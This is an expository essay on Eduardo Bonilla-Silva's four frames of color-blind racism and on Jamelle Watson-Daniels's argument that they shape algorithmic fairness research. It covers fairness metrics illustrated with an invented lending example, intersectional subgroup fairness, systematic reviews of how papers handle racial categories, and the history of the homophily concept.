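# Color-Blind Racism in Algorithmic Fairness Research: How Its Frames Hide Discrimination and What Researchers Propose Instead

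## Color-blind racism, its four frames and algorithmic fairness

Color-blind racism is sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva's name for an ideology that justifies racial inequality with explanations that do not mention race. People can hold it without racist intent. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, a field mostly within computer science and statistics, define, measure and try to reduce unfair treatment of groups or individuals by algorithms, such as programs that score loan applicants. The two literatures developed largely apart until Jamelle Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, argued that the ideology also shapes how researchers reason about algorithms.

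### Ideology and prejudice

The encyclopedia entry *Color-Blind Racism*, by Bonilla-Silva and Christian, starts from a puzzle in United States opinion polls. White Americans say they do not mind neighbors of another race or interracial marriage, and they endorse integration in principle. In the same polls, they object to affirmative action (measures in hiring or university admission that favor members of groups that have suffered discrimination) and to busing (sending children to schools outside their neighborhood to mix the schools by race).

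One explanation is that respondents hide their prejudice. Bonilla-Silva offers another, because he rejects the usual view of racism as something inside people's heads. In that view, beliefs about races produce hostile attitudes, which lead to discriminatory acts. His example is a person who believes a sexual stereotype about Black people, comes to fear Black men, and then lynches one. He had already called the theories in his field "inadequate and simplistic" in *Rethinking Racism* (1997). His own account begins with material rewards, which in some societies differ substantially by race. Members of the group that receives more develop practices, and an ideology, that preserve their advantage. Under Jim Crow, the system of legal segregation in the American South, the ideology held that Black people were inferior by nature. Few people now say so in public, and Bonilla-Silva claims that a subtler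 set of explanations now serves the same purpose.

Bonilla-Silva's evidence comes from two projects of the late 1990s. The first was a 1997 survey of 600 students, 451 of them white, in social science courses at three universities, followed by interviews with 41 of the white students, as Bonilla-Silva (2002) reports in *The Linguistics of Color Blind Racism*. The second, the 1998 Detroit Area Study, covered 400 Black and white adults in three counties and included interviews with 83 of them. The archive record, Bonilla-Silva's *Detroit Area Study, 1998* (2010), gives a response rate of 68 percent. He relied on interviews because he distrusted questionnaires. In *I am not a racist but*, Bonilla-Silva and Forman (2000) found that white students appeared more prejudiced in conversation than on the survey. Neither sample represents the country, and both are now nearly thirty years old.

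Bonilla-Silva published the analysis as a book, *Racism without Racists*, in 2003. In the fourth edition (2014), he still wrote that an "overwhelming majority" of the white respondents used the explanations he had identified. Watson-Daniels notes that Black respondents used them directly much less often, but Bonilla-Silva holds that the ideology dominates American discussion of race.

### The four frames

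Bonilla-Silva identified four frames that are central to the ideology. He defines frames as "set paths for interpreting information", and each one leads the people who use it to a predictable explanation of a racial disparity.

Bonilla-Silva considers abstract liberalism the foundation of color-blind racism. People who use this frame apply ideas from political liberalism, such as equal opportunity or the principle that government should not force social change, and from economic liberalism, such as individual choice, to racial matters without considering the conditions people start from. Sue, a student, said of minority applicants to universities that "they should have the same opportunities as everyone else". Bonilla-Silva does not object to this principle, which the civil rights movement fought for. He calls Sue's use of it abstract because she treats applicants as if they started from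 equal positions, when minorities remain badly underrepresented in good schools and jobs. Jim, a software salesman in Detroit, compared hiring to choosing among brands of beer and asked why the government should make one brand cheaper. Bonilla-Silva responds that the comparison is a poor one because employers still discriminate and people find as many as 80 percent of jobs through informal networks.

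People who use the naturalization frame present racial patterns as natural. The standard example is the claim that segregation happens because people of every background "gravitate toward likeness". Bill, a manager in a manufacturing firm, told his interviewer that elephants group together, cheetahs group together, and nobody can force them to mix. He did not mention that white buyers look for white neighborhoods and that real estate agents, bankers and sellers help them do so. About half of the respondents used this frame, which made it the least common of the four.

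Cultural racism explains a group's position by its supposed values or habits, as in the claim that "Mexicans do not put much emphasis on education." Bonilla-Silva regards it as the successor to the older claim of biological inferiority. Kim, a student, gave a crude version when she said that Black people would not be poor if they worked hard. Ann, another student, spoke sympathetically of single parents who have to put the rent before college. Bonilla-Silva classes both answers under the same frame because Ann also left out discrimination in the markets for jobs, housing and education. This makes the category very wide. He counts the liberal sociologist William Julius Wilson and the radical philosopher Cornel West among the scholars who revived the idea of a "culture of poverty." His reasoning about Ann implies that an account of family life or habits escapes the frame only if it also considers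 discrimination.

The fourth frame, minimization, is the suggestion that discrimination no longer has much effect on how minorities fare. "It's better now than in the past" is a typical phrase. Speakers may also count only openly racist acts as discrimination, which excludes most of what Bonilla-Silva means by the word. In the Detroit survey, 82.5 percent of white and 89.5 percent of Black respondents disagreed that discrimination against Black people was "no longer a problem". But only 32.9 percent of white respondents, compared with 60.5 percent of Black respondents, agreed that present-day discrimination explains the position of Black people as a group.

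Bonilla-Silva sometimes reads more into individual interviews than the words support. Mary, a student, had "absolutely no doubt" that employers pass over minorities because of race, but wanted to compare credentials before she called a particular decision discrimination. He concludes that she thinks most complaints are bogus, but she did not say that. An investigator who took the complaints seriously would also want to see the credentials.

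Respondents rarely used one frame alone. Diane opposed affirmative action on grounds of merit, then wondered whether some Black students lacked parents to push them. The frames also depend on each other logically. Identical treatment amounts to equal opportunity only if discrimination has more or less ended, so a speaker who relies on abstract liberalism also has to minimize racism, and can use culture to explain any remaining gap that somebody points out. Bonilla-Silva writes that the frames are not "totally without foundation". He agrees that people of color in the United States are better off than at any earlier time, but he criticizes speakers who say this without adding that people of color still face systematic discrimination and remain well behind white people.

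Other scholars interpret the same attitudes differently. Bonilla-Silva and Christian describe "racial optimists," such as the political scientist Paul Sniderman, as believing that white Americans really have become more tolerant and that their objections to affirmative action have no racial motive. The psychologist David Sears disagrees, arguing, according to a National Academies review, that much of the opposition comes more from anti-Black feeling than from race-neutral political values.

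Bonilla-Silva challenges the principled reading by comparing answers within the Detroit survey. Among white respondents, 75.2 percent approved of more federal spending on the environment and 59.7 percent of more for social security, but only 31.7 percent wanted more for programs to assist Black people. A general dislike of government spending cannot explain that pattern. A principled objection to any program that selects beneficiaries by race could, however, and the percentages do not distinguish people with that objection from prejudiced people. This distinction matters little to Bonilla-Silva because he examines how an explanation helps keep inequality in place, whatever the speaker feels. Evidence of a speaker's goodwill therefore cannot count against his theory.

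He has since helped apply the approach to physics and physics education, co-authoring a 2023 interview study of "race-evasive frames" in both fields, according to Duke University's *African & African American Studies Faculty Database*.

### Algorithmic fairness and its measures

Bonilla-Silva studies how people talk about race, while researchers in algorithmic fairness start with numbers. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) describe a rush of attempts to define fairness quantitatively, with "wildly inconsistent terminology", though the underlying math is simpler than the terminology suggests.

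Suppose a lender wants to predict who will repay a loan. Its developers collect records of past borrowers. Each record contains inputs, such as income and credit history, and a label, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. In this case, the label is whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm looks for patterns that connect the inputs to the label. The resulting model gives each new applicant a score, such as 0.8 for an estimated 80 percent chance of repayment. The lender then chooses a threshold, perhaps 0.5, and approves everyone who scores above it. The lender will set a higher threshold if a bad loan costs it more than rejecting someone who would have repaid.

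The lender now checks the model on 200 past borrowers with known outcomes, 100 from each of two groups. The counts are invented, and for simplicity the model gives only two scores.

| Score and decision | What the borrower did | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, approve | repaid | 40 | 16 |
| 0.8, approve | defaulted | 10 | 4 |
| 0.2, refuse | repaid | 10 | 16 |
| 0.2, refuse | defaulted | 40 | 64 |
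| All borrowers | | 100 | 100 |

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook chapter *Classification* reduces them to essentially three, each requiring some statistic to be the same in every group.

Equal selection rates means that the same share of each group gets the favorable decision, or P(approve | group A) = P(approve | group B). The model fails this test because it approves 50 of 100 borrowers in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. Passing the test would not guarantee fair treatment. An employer could hire from two groups at the same rate but choose carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The people hired carelessly would perform worse, and their group would get a bad record through no fault of its own.

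The requirement of equal error rates compares people with the same label, in this case repaid or defaulted. P(approve | repaid, group) must be the same for both groups, and so must P(approve | defaulted, group). The model would have refused 10 of the 50 people who repaid in group A (20 percent) and 16 of the 32 who repaid in group B (50 percent). It would have approved 10 of the 50 defaulters in group A (20 percent) and 4 of the 68 in group B (about 6 percent). The model therefore violates both conditions, and creditworthy people in group B are harmed most.

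A model is calibrated by group if a score means the same thing for everyone, that is, if P(repaid | score r, group) = r. The model here meets this criterion exactly. Of the borrowers with a score of 0.8, 40 of 50 in group A and 16 of 20 in group B repaid, which is 80 percent in each group. Of those with a score of 0.2, 10 of 50 in group A and 16 of 80 in group B repaid, which is 20 percent in each group.

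So the model is fair by one measure and unfair by two, and better arithmetic will not change that. The measures conflict because the groups have different base rates, meaning that 50 percent of group A repaid but only 32 percent of group B did. If the lender equalized selection rates by approving 30 more people from group B, picked at random from its low scorers, an average of 24 of them would default. Approved borrowers in group B would then repay 44 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent in group A.

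This is an instance of a general result. Shah states in the lecture *Fair Classification* that no model can satisfy more than one of three conditions (equal selection rates, equal error rates and equally reliable predictions) except in degenerate cases, such as when groups have identical base rates. The conflict became widely known through the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants.

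Models tend to be calibrated even when developers don't aim for it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a standard model, with no adjustment for fairness, to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida. They found it close to calibrated for each of the three largest racial groups. This is expected in theory if the model can detect group membership from its inputs. A developer who reports only calibration is therefore reporting the measure that ordinary training was most likely to satisfy.

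Calibration and equal error rates also both depend on the label, since each is measured against the recorded outcome as if it were the truth about a person. The three authors warn that equal error rates do no good when the record itself reflects past injustice. Selection rates don't have this problem because they can be computed without the label.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more without adequate justification. SHRM's *What are disparate impact and disparate treatment?*, a guide for personnel managers, illustrates both with a hiring test. An employer who tests only certain minority applicants engages in disparate treatment. If the employer tests everyone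 and the results disproportionately screen out minority applicants, the issue is disparate impact.

Congress made it unlawful to "discriminate" in the civil rights statutes of the 1960s but did not define the word, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *The Origins of Disparate Impact and How it Works*, and federal agencies then interpreted the statutes to cover discriminatory effects. Under the Constitution, however, courts recognize only claims of disparate treatment, as the legal text *Class Claims* explains.

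The choice of concept has practical consequences for algorithms. The same advocacy organization argues in *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) that laws against disparate treatment, which usually require intent, are inadequate for algorithms because few developers set out to discriminate and many models are trade secrets or too complex to inspect. The difficulty exists whether or not one shares the organization's politics, since an outsider with the right records can count approvals by group but may not be able to determine the developer's intentions or how the model works.

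Computer scientists have borrowed the legal term "disparate impact" and changed its meaning. In technical papers it often refers only to unequal selection rates, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out. Some researchers connect it to the 80 percent rule, which comes from discussions of disparate impact law and flags a selection rate below four fifths of another group's. The ratio in the invented table is 20 to 50, or 40 percent, so the rule would flag it. In law, such a ratio starts the inquiry, and the decision maker may still be able to justify the selection rule that produced it.

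## How the frames are said to shape fairness research

Watson-Daniels argues that much research on algorithmic fairness starts from a racial harm but ends up answering a question that has little to do with racism. Researchers notice that an algorithm treats Black people worse, someone redescribes the problem without its history, and later work addresses the new description. This can happen without anyone intending it. The sociologist Jessie Daniels had already applied the idea of color-blind racism to the technology industry and internet studies in 2015.

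### The change of question

Watson-Daniels sorts projects by whether they begin with an algorithm or with an institution known for racism. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru began with an algorithm when they measured the error rates of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs had the highest error rates for darker-skinned women, which Watson-Daniels connects to male privilege and colorism (prejudice based on skin shade). The news organization ProPublica began with an institution when it examined the COMPAS risk score in 2016. Both kinds of project have to apply ideas from one discipline in another, and Watson-Daniels thinks researchers often lose the connection to racism when they do this.

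Watson-Daniels's main example is a shift in discussion from "how do we measure the racial disparities of algorithms?" to "are race considerations legal or fair in the first place?" She attributes this shift to two frames. People who rely on abstract liberalism see identical treatment as the neutral starting point and any correction as a preference. People who minimize racism leave it to others to prove that racism still matters. Scholars who set out to measure a disparity then spend their time defending the decision to measure it. Watson-Daniels expects the same shift in medicine, from worry about algorithms that discriminate against Black patients to worry that race-aware algorithms are unfair to white patients.

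The medical case is a prediction, and Watson-Daniels does not follow any single project from the first question to the second. The second question is also reasonable. A US developer who uses race as a model input risks a claim of disparate treatment, so somebody has to ask whether the law allows it, and people can also ask in good faith whether it is fair. Her complaint has force when the second question replaces the first, as would happen if a company's lawyers objected to race as an input and the company responded by no longer comparing the model's error rates by race.

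### Intersectionality as a matter of subgroups

Watson-Daniels has more evidence about how researchers have treated intersectionality, a term that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined for the way racism and sexism combine. Black women needed to establish that they faced a distinct form of discrimination, because the legal precedents concerned Black men or white women. *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022), by the philosopher Youjin Kong, finds that most computer scientists who use the idea call an algorithm intersectionally fair if some statistic, such as the chance of a favorable decision, is about the same in every subgroup. Kong summarizes the argument in *Unfairness in AI* (Blog of the APA, 2022) with a hiring example, in which three attributes with two values each give eight subgroups, and the algorithm passes if members of all eight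 have a 30 percent chance of getting the job.

Researchers had a good reason to look at subgroups. Kong quotes an example by Michael Kearns and colleagues in which a classifier gives the favorable result to Black men and white women and to nobody else. If the four groups are the same size, half of Black people and half of white people get the favorable result, and so do half of men and half of women. Anyone who checks race and gender separately will find perfect equality, although the classifier rejects every Black woman. Buolamwini and Gebru's audit found a real gap of this kind. As Kong reports the figures, the error rates of three companies' programs ranged from 20.8 to 34.7 percent for Black women. They were 0.7 to 12.0 percent for Black men, 1.7 to 7.1 percent for white women and at most 0.3 percent for white men. (The audit sorted the photographs by skin type, which Kong treats as race.)

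Kong mainly objects that parity among subgroups addresses categories but not oppression. The face programs may have failed on Black women because the image collections contained so few of them. Kong suggests that the low-paid workers who gather such images may think of white or male faces when they look for human faces, and that teams of mostly white, male engineers would struggle to notice the gap. A company could equalize its error rates without changing any of this.

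With 30 two-valued attributes, the approach produces 2<sup>30</sup> subgroups, more than a billion, and most would contain almost nobody. Researchers can study only subgroups large enough for reliable statistics, as Kearns and colleagues do, but then they may exclude people who are scarce in the data because of the oppression they face. Some groups do not appear in the data at all. Operators of airport body scanners have to select "male" or "female" for each traveler, so nobody can use those records to calculate a false alarm rate for Black nonbinary travelers.

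Finally, Kong doubts that equal rates are always fair. If a philosophy department admits a third of 30 white male applicants and a third of 3 Black female applicants, it takes ten men and one woman, in a field where Black women are already very rare. Kong thinks fairness might require admitting two or all three of the women.

Watson-Daniels compares this history to a filter through which computer scientists turned a concept about power and oppression into a method for combining identity categories. Researchers asked "is it computationally feasible to consider all possible subgroup combinations?" instead of asking whether people at some intersection face a distinct kind of discrimination.

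That question is less of a diversion than Kong implies. Suppose an auditor has records for 25 creditworthy Black women and finds that a lender's model refused 5 of them, or 20 percent. With so few cases, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 36 percent, so the auditor can't tell whether the model treats them unusually badly. With 2,500 cases, the interval would be about 18 to 22 percent. Anyone who wants to know how an algorithm treats Black women faces this problem, including people who have read Crenshaw closely. Kong's point about priorities still holds, because although a statistician can calculate how many records a reliable estimate needs, deciding which groups are worth the cost of collecting more records is a political choice.

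In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern in 30 papers on AI fairness and intersectionality. They took six themes from the scholarship on intersectionality and counted a paper as engaging with a theme if it answered, even implicitly, at least one of three or four questions about it. By this lenient standard, 97 percent of the papers engaged with complexity, which in this field often means handling many groups at once, but only 57 percent engaged with social context and 53 percent with power. One team combined two columns of data into a variable called "EthnicMarital" and presented this as a step toward intersectional fairness. About 14 of the 22 papers that cited the scholarship engaged with power, compared with 2 of the 8 that didn't cite it. None of the 11 engineering papers engaged with power.

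These results support Kong's description well, although for many of the papers the finding may rest on one reader's judgment. They don't show what causes the pattern. Ovalle and colleagues suggest "cultural denial", in which people know about discrimination but don't openly acknowledge it, and this is close to Watson-Daniels's view. They also point to publishing incentives in computer science. Watson-Daniels mentions that scholars in other fields have misread intersectionality too. An ideology found throughout American society could produce those misreadings, but so could the ordinary loss of detail when scholars borrow an idea from another discipline.

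Some researchers also kept the connection to racism and sexism. Kong treats the work of James Foulds and his coauthors as a leading example of the subgroup approach, but in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) write that researchers need to connect bias in algorithms to bias in society, which they describe as a long-standing concern of civil rights and feminist scholars.

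### "Racism", "bias" and neutrality

Watson-Daniels also objects that researchers who take up a problem because of racism often write about "bias" instead. She accepts the general word when a project covers several kinds of unfairness, since many fairness measures apply equally well to gender or age. She criticizes researchers whose only stated concern is racism but who choose "bias" because it sounds neutral. She thinks racism will be harder to deal with if researchers avoid naming it.

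She thinks the choice of words reflects a confusion between neutrality and objectivity. Scientists learn to keep their preferences out of their results, but she warns against assuming that this requires leaving race out of an analysis, because color-blind racism works by making inequality look neutral. In the previous section's invented example, an analyst who deleted the group column from the lender's records could not discover that the model refused half of the creditworthy applicants in group B. Deleting the column would remove information about race without making the analysis more objective.

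She also suggests that color-blind racism might be more prominent among scientists than elsewhere. She has no data on this, and says in a footnote that she will not discuss objectivity in detail.

The argument as a whole is also an interpretation, which Watson-Daniels illustrates with papers she selected. She did not sample fairness research and count how often each frame occurs. She applies the frames unevenly. Abstract liberalism appears in her discussion of fairness measures, and minimization in her account of scholars who have to defend their topic. She describes naturalization and cultural racism but does not identify either in a particular piece of fairness research.

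### What systematic readings found

Other researchers have read the literature systematically, though none set out to count Bonilla-Silva's frames. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) studied 60 papers from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. They selected papers that had a fairness term in the abstract and mentioned race or racism in the text. Abdu then coded each paper line by line.

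In 24 of the 60 papers, the researchers never divided people by race. They mentioned race only as an example or discussed it only as a concept. Another 12 papers contained formal methods for "groups" that could be defined by race, gender or anything else. The remaining 24 named specific racial categories but used 14 different schemes, none of which matched the one in the US census. Eleven papers compared only Black and white people. Three of the 24 disclosed how they handled multiracial people: one put them in a "mixed" group, one counted them as "other" and one excluded them.

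Only 13 of the 60 papers included any reason for the choice of categories, and some of those reasons were practical. One team kept the categories from the Los Angeles City Attorney's records, and another used only two groups because some of the algorithms it compared could not handle more. In a 2018 paper, researchers who had no data on race or any other sensitive trait used the first two-valued column in the dataset as a substitute.

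Abdu and colleagues attribute much of this to the values of academic computer science. Computer scientists prize methods that perform well and work in many settings, and a method that depends on the history of one group seems less general. Half of the papers expressed values related to performance, and 45 percent expressed values related to justice. The phrase "sensitive attribute", which comes from privacy research, often appeared alongside performance values but rarely alongside justice values. Forty-five percent of the papers mentioned race as a legally protected category, while only a few treated it as a matter of appearance or ethnic origin.

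Abdu and colleagues acknowledge that FAccT has since become more self-critical, and it published both their critique and Kong's. But the habit they describe has persisted. At the 2024 conference, Mickel complained in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* that researchers still pay little attention to justifying their racial categories.

Field, Waseem and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP*, did similar work on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. They searched the field's main archive for "race", "racial" and "racism", found 165 papers and kept 79. The discarded papers included 37 that used "racism" only as a label for abusive text and 30 that mentioned race only as motivation, related work or a topic for the future. Some of those 30 probably fit Watson-Daniels's description, since race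 motivated the work and then disappeared from it, but the survey does not say how many.

More than half of the 79 papers concerned abusive language or the analysis of society and social media. None concerned machine translation or coreference resolution, in which a program works out which words refer to the same person or thing. An earlier survey of "bias" in language technology found 8 papers on translation and 20 on coreference. Field and colleagues also observe that researchers who look for racial bias in language systems usually find it. Studies that find no bias are harder to publish, so the true rate is probably lower, but the observation still suggests that the neglected tasks are worth checking.

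More recent reviews point in a similar direction. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) covers 189 papers from ten years of research and reports that ideas of bias are narrow and centered on gender. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of AI ethics and safety papers from ten publication venues, found 77 that name Black communities. That figure is a lower bound, partly because the study coded only titles and abstracts and missed abstracts that refer to Black people indirectly, for example as "dark-skinned patients". A paper that uses that phrase may still examine the disparity that concerns Watson-Daniels, so word counts can make a field look more evasive than it is.

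### Ideology or inattention

Together, these studies show that researchers often treat race carelessly and, at least in language technology, study it less than gender. Color-blind racism could explain both findings, but so could haste, lack of data and a preference for general methods.

The explanations make different predictions. If researchers drop race because they like abstraction, they should drop gender about as often. If color-blind racism is responsible, they should drop race more often than gender from projects that began with a comparable harm. The 12 abstract papers in Abdu's sample, in which race is interchangeable with other traits, fit the first prediction. The gap that Field and colleagues found in translation and coreference fits the second.

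But that gap also has a technical explanation. English pronouns show gender, and many languages mark it in their grammar, so a researcher can test for gender bias by swapping "he" and "she". Race has no such marker, so researchers often use typically Black and typically white first names, but Field and colleagues note that these work poorly across languages, regions and periods. Some researchers who tested several languages left out racial bias for this reason. Field and colleagues reject the idea that race is less relevant to some tasks than to others. They may be right, but race can be relevant to a task and still be harder to study than gender.

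A better test would compare papers whose introductions describe a racial harm with a matched set whose introductions describe a harm to women, and record whether the harmed group still appears in each paper's research question, data, results and conclusion. None of these reviews did this. Their samples also can't show how many researchers avoided race altogether. Abdu's and Field's teams selected papers containing words such as "race", which excludes researchers who never used them.

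### A survey measure of the frames

Bonilla-Silva found the frames in interviews, which leaves open whether they form one ideology. Hamilton, Hartmann and Larson tested this in *Assessing and Extending Colorblind Racism Theory Using National Survey Data* (2022), using a nationally representative American survey from 2014. They applied confirmatory factor analysis, a method that estimates how strongly the answers to several questions reflect one underlying attitude. Each question receives a loading between −1 and 1, and the square of that loading is the share of variation in the answers that the attitude accounts for. They began with eight questions and kept six.

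| Statement or explanation | Frame | Loading | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race no longer matters in the US | Minimization | 0.90 | 81% |
| Racism will soon be a thing of the past | Minimization | 0.63 | 40% |
| Race divides Americans today | Minimization (if the person disagrees) | −0.35 | 12.5% |
| Everyone now has equal opportunity | Abstract liberalism | 0.35 | 12.5% |
| Anyone who works hard can succeed | Abstract liberalism | 0.23 | 5% |
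| Family upbringing explains Black disadvantage | Cultural racism | −0.11 | 1% |

Naturalization is missing because the survey had no suitable question, and Hamilton and colleagues doubt that a questionnaire could easily capture a frame that people use as a rhetorical device. They also dropped a question about whether people should be seen as individuals, because the answers were almost unrelated to those for the other questions. This result fits poorly with a theory in which individualism is central, although they suggest that the question's wording may have been ambiguous.

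Hamilton and colleagues report that the model fits the answers to the six questions well. (The article gives the error measure as 0.047 in the text and 0.039 in a table, both below the usual limit of 0.08.) But the score mostly measures minimization. The model fit well only after they allowed the two questions on abstract liberalism to share a source of variation separate from the common attitude, which gives little support to Bonilla-Silva's view that this frame is the foundation of the others. Cultural racism contributes little to the score, and even the direction of its loading is unclear. If higher answers mean that family upbringing is more important, as the article's description of the scale suggests, then people who blamed family upbringing were slightly less color-blind, though Hamilton and colleagues interpret the result the opposite way.

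People with higher scores were less likely to attribute Black disadvantage to discrimination, laws or schools. They were also less likely to favor special consideration for Black people in hiring and admissions, but this link nearly disappeared once the model included their views on the causes of disadvantage. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that color-blind racism affects policy views by making people less aware of structural causes, but they concede that a single survey can't show which attitude came first. The result is also somewhat circular, since a person who thinks that race no longer matters can hardly name racial discrimination as an important cause. The respondents were members of the public, so their answers don't show how common the frames are among people who design fairness measures.

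### When a frame gets in the way

Because Bonilla-Silva's categories are broad, the thesis risks fitting any paper, however it treats race. A critic can call a paper color-blind if it leaves race out. If the paper includes race as a variable, it may face the objection in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) that researchers reduce race to a single dimension with a handful of values. If its authors find a disparity and attribute it to something other than racism, a critic can accuse them of minimization.

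Some research leaves out race because its results don't depend on race. For example, the conflict between fairness measures described in the previous section follows from unequal base rates, whether the groups are Black and white borrowers or tenants and homeowners. A mathematician who proves this for any two groups isn't hiding anything, and people concerned about racism can use the proof.

Calling an explanation a frame also doesn't make it false. A bank executive might say that a gap in loan approvals merely reflects a gap in repayment, and might say it to end the conversation. Whatever the executive's motive, one would still have to check the bank's records to see whether one group repaid less often. If it did, the next questions would be why, and whether the bank had offered both groups the same terms. Bonilla-Silva's theory is useful for predicting that people will stop before they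 reach those questions, but not for answering them.

Watson-Daniels admits some of the theory's limits. She deals with racism in the United States, mainly against Black people. She defends that focus by arguing that desegregation, affirmative action and other measures designed for Black Americans have benefited other groups too. She also treats racism as an ideology, and refers readers to the philosopher J. L. A. Garcia for the problems with this approach. She cites another philosopher, Derrick Darby, who wants moral arguments about racial inequality that hold however one explains the inequality. With such an argument, a critic could object to a lender's decisions without first proving what caused the inequality.

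The thesis is easier to test if it is narrowed to say that a frame is a barrier to research when it leads researchers to skip a check that could have changed the finding. Watson-Daniels does not propose this test, but it keeps what is most useful in her account and requires no judgment about anyone's motives. Applying it means identifying a disparity, the explanation someone gave for it and the check that the explanation made seem unnecessary, and then running that check. Replacing "racism" with "bias" would not be a barrier in a paper that still reported its results by race, because no check was skipped. A team's decision to leave race out of its records for the sake of neutrality would be one if a comparison by race could have revealed a disparity.

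The choice of categories can remove a check in the same way. Three of the papers in Abdu's sample compared white people with everyone else, and Abdu and colleagues warn that someone could hide discrimination by choosing categories that show parity. Suppose a lender approves 50 percent of white applicants, 70 percent of Asian applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants, with equal numbers of Asian and Black applicants. The approval rate for non-white applicants is also 50 percent, so the lender appears to treat everyone alike. An analyst who accepts that result has no reason to look further, but separating the two groups would reverse the conclusion. If both groups had approval rates of 50 percent, the original finding would still hold, whatever the analyst's reasons for combining them.

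## Naturalization: segregation and group differences treated as facts of nature

Most people's close friends belong to their own racial group. A researcher can attribute this to a preference for similar people, as Bill did when he compared people to elephants and cheetahs, or first ask who was able to meet whom. Researchers face a similar choice with crime statistics. If police rearrest members of one group more often than members of another, a researcher can treat the difference as a fact about the groups or ask what led the police to make those arrests.

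Watson-Daniels, like Bonilla-Silva, illustrates naturalization with housing. The media scholar Wendy Hui Kyong Chun and the architect Laura Kurgan make much the same criticism of social network models in their own terms, though Watson-Daniels does not apply the frame to those models. She also criticizes the use of arrest data without calling it naturalization. The frame fits that case more loosely, since a statistician may take a rate as given in a calculation without believing that it is natural.

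### A housing project in Pittsburgh

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton introduced the word "homophily" in a 1954 essay for the tendency of friendships to form between people who are alike in some respect. They coined "heterophily" for the opposite. Part of their evidence came from Addison Terrace, a public housing project in Pittsburgh with about 800 families, roughly half Black and half white. *Homophily* (Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues, 2019) and *Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks* (Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan, 2021) use Merton's papers at Columbia University to examine how the two men reached their conclusions.

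Interviewers asked residents of almost every household more than 100 questions, but Lazarsfeld and Merton based their main finding on three. Residents named their three closest friends, said whether Black and white people should live together in housing projects, and said whether the two groups got along in this one. Lazarsfeld and Merton called residents "liberal" if they favored mixed housing and thought the groups got along, "illiberal" if they opposed it and thought the groups did not, and "ambivalent" if they opposed it in principle but admitted that it worked at Addison Terrace. Among white residents, 34 percent were liberal, 45 percent ambivalent and 21 percent illiberal.

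Lazarsfeld and Merton then compared the friendships with those expected by chance. White liberals chose other liberals 43 percent more often than expected and illiberals 53 percent less often. Illiberals chose each other 30 percent more often than expected. The essay calls this pattern value homophily, because the friends shared an opinion.

All these figures leave out the Black residents, 88 percent of whom were liberal. Lazarsfeld and Merton explained in a footnote that too few Black residents with friends in the project held the other views. When nearly everyone in a group agrees, the data can't show whether its members prefer friends who agree with them. But this doesn't justify ignoring friendships between white and Black liberals, and Albrecht and colleagues found no table in the archive that sorted the two groups together by opinion. Lazarsfeld and Merton were also less strict with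 small numbers elsewhere. Their 30 percent figure for illiberals comes from 12 friendships, where 9 were expected by chance. A difference of 3 often occurs by chance with numbers this small, and they conceded that the result was not statistically significant.

In an unpublished 1949 book manuscript, also in the archive, Merton, Patricia Salter West and Marie Jahoda wrote that homophily is "not a fixed tendency" and that it results from social and cultural forces in particular circumstances. Kurgan and colleagues argue that the 1954 essay turned this local and conditional observation into a general principle of human behavior. This criticism is only partly fair, because in the essay Lazarsfeld and Merton call the question of whether birds of a feather flock together "egregiously misleading" and, in a footnote, describe homophily and heterophily as "descriptive, not interpretative, concepts."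 Merton also signed the social scientists' statement against segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools.

Lazarsfeld and Merton reported that friendships were almost entirely within race. But the management of Addison Terrace had assigned Black and white families to separate buildings, except for one building that it divided by floor. Women accounted for three quarters of the friendships analyzed, and they had met their friends mostly as neighbors, and next most often in the laundry. They were therefore choosing friends mainly from people of their own race whom the management had housed nearby. The analysis covered only about 650 friendships, a third of those that residents named, mostly because more than half of the named friends lived elsewhere. The cards that recorded who had named whom are lost, so nobody can calculate how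 much of the racial pattern came from the building assignments.

Even the residents' length of stay depended on discrimination. Families had to leave once they earned more than a certain amount. White families moved on quickly, but Black families tended to stay because employers paid them less and lenders largely shut them out of federally insured mortgages. One Black resident told an interviewer that zoning laws kept her out of nice neighborhoods and that Addison Terrace was the best she could do, but in a dataset of addresses she would appear to have chosen to stay.

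### From observed ties to assumed preferences

By 2019, Kurgan and colleagues had counted 1,777 academic papers on homophily, and computer science was among the fields that used the term most. Albrecht and colleagues argue that Merton and his coauthors treated homophily as a pattern that needed an explanation, but that many network scientists now assume it and use it to explain other patterns. For example, a well-known textbook by David Easley and Jon Kleinberg presents racially uniform neighborhoods as one of the most visible effects of homophily, although the original study took place in a housing project where the management had already separated residents by race.

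In *Reimagining Networks*, an interview in The New Inquiry, Chun says that the concept of homophily "naturalizes racism and obscures institutional and economic factors." Her most useful example is a white family that moves away when Black neighbors arrive. The move appears in the data as a tie to other white people, and a model that explains ties by liking will count it as affection for one's own group, even though aversion to another group would produce the same data.

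Chun and her coauthors sometimes overstate how far the field treats segregation as natural. They say that a standard 2001 review of homophily research, by Miller McPherson and two colleagues, attributes racial division to personal choice. But by their own summary, the review lists geography as the most basic source of homophily, followed by family ties and organizations.

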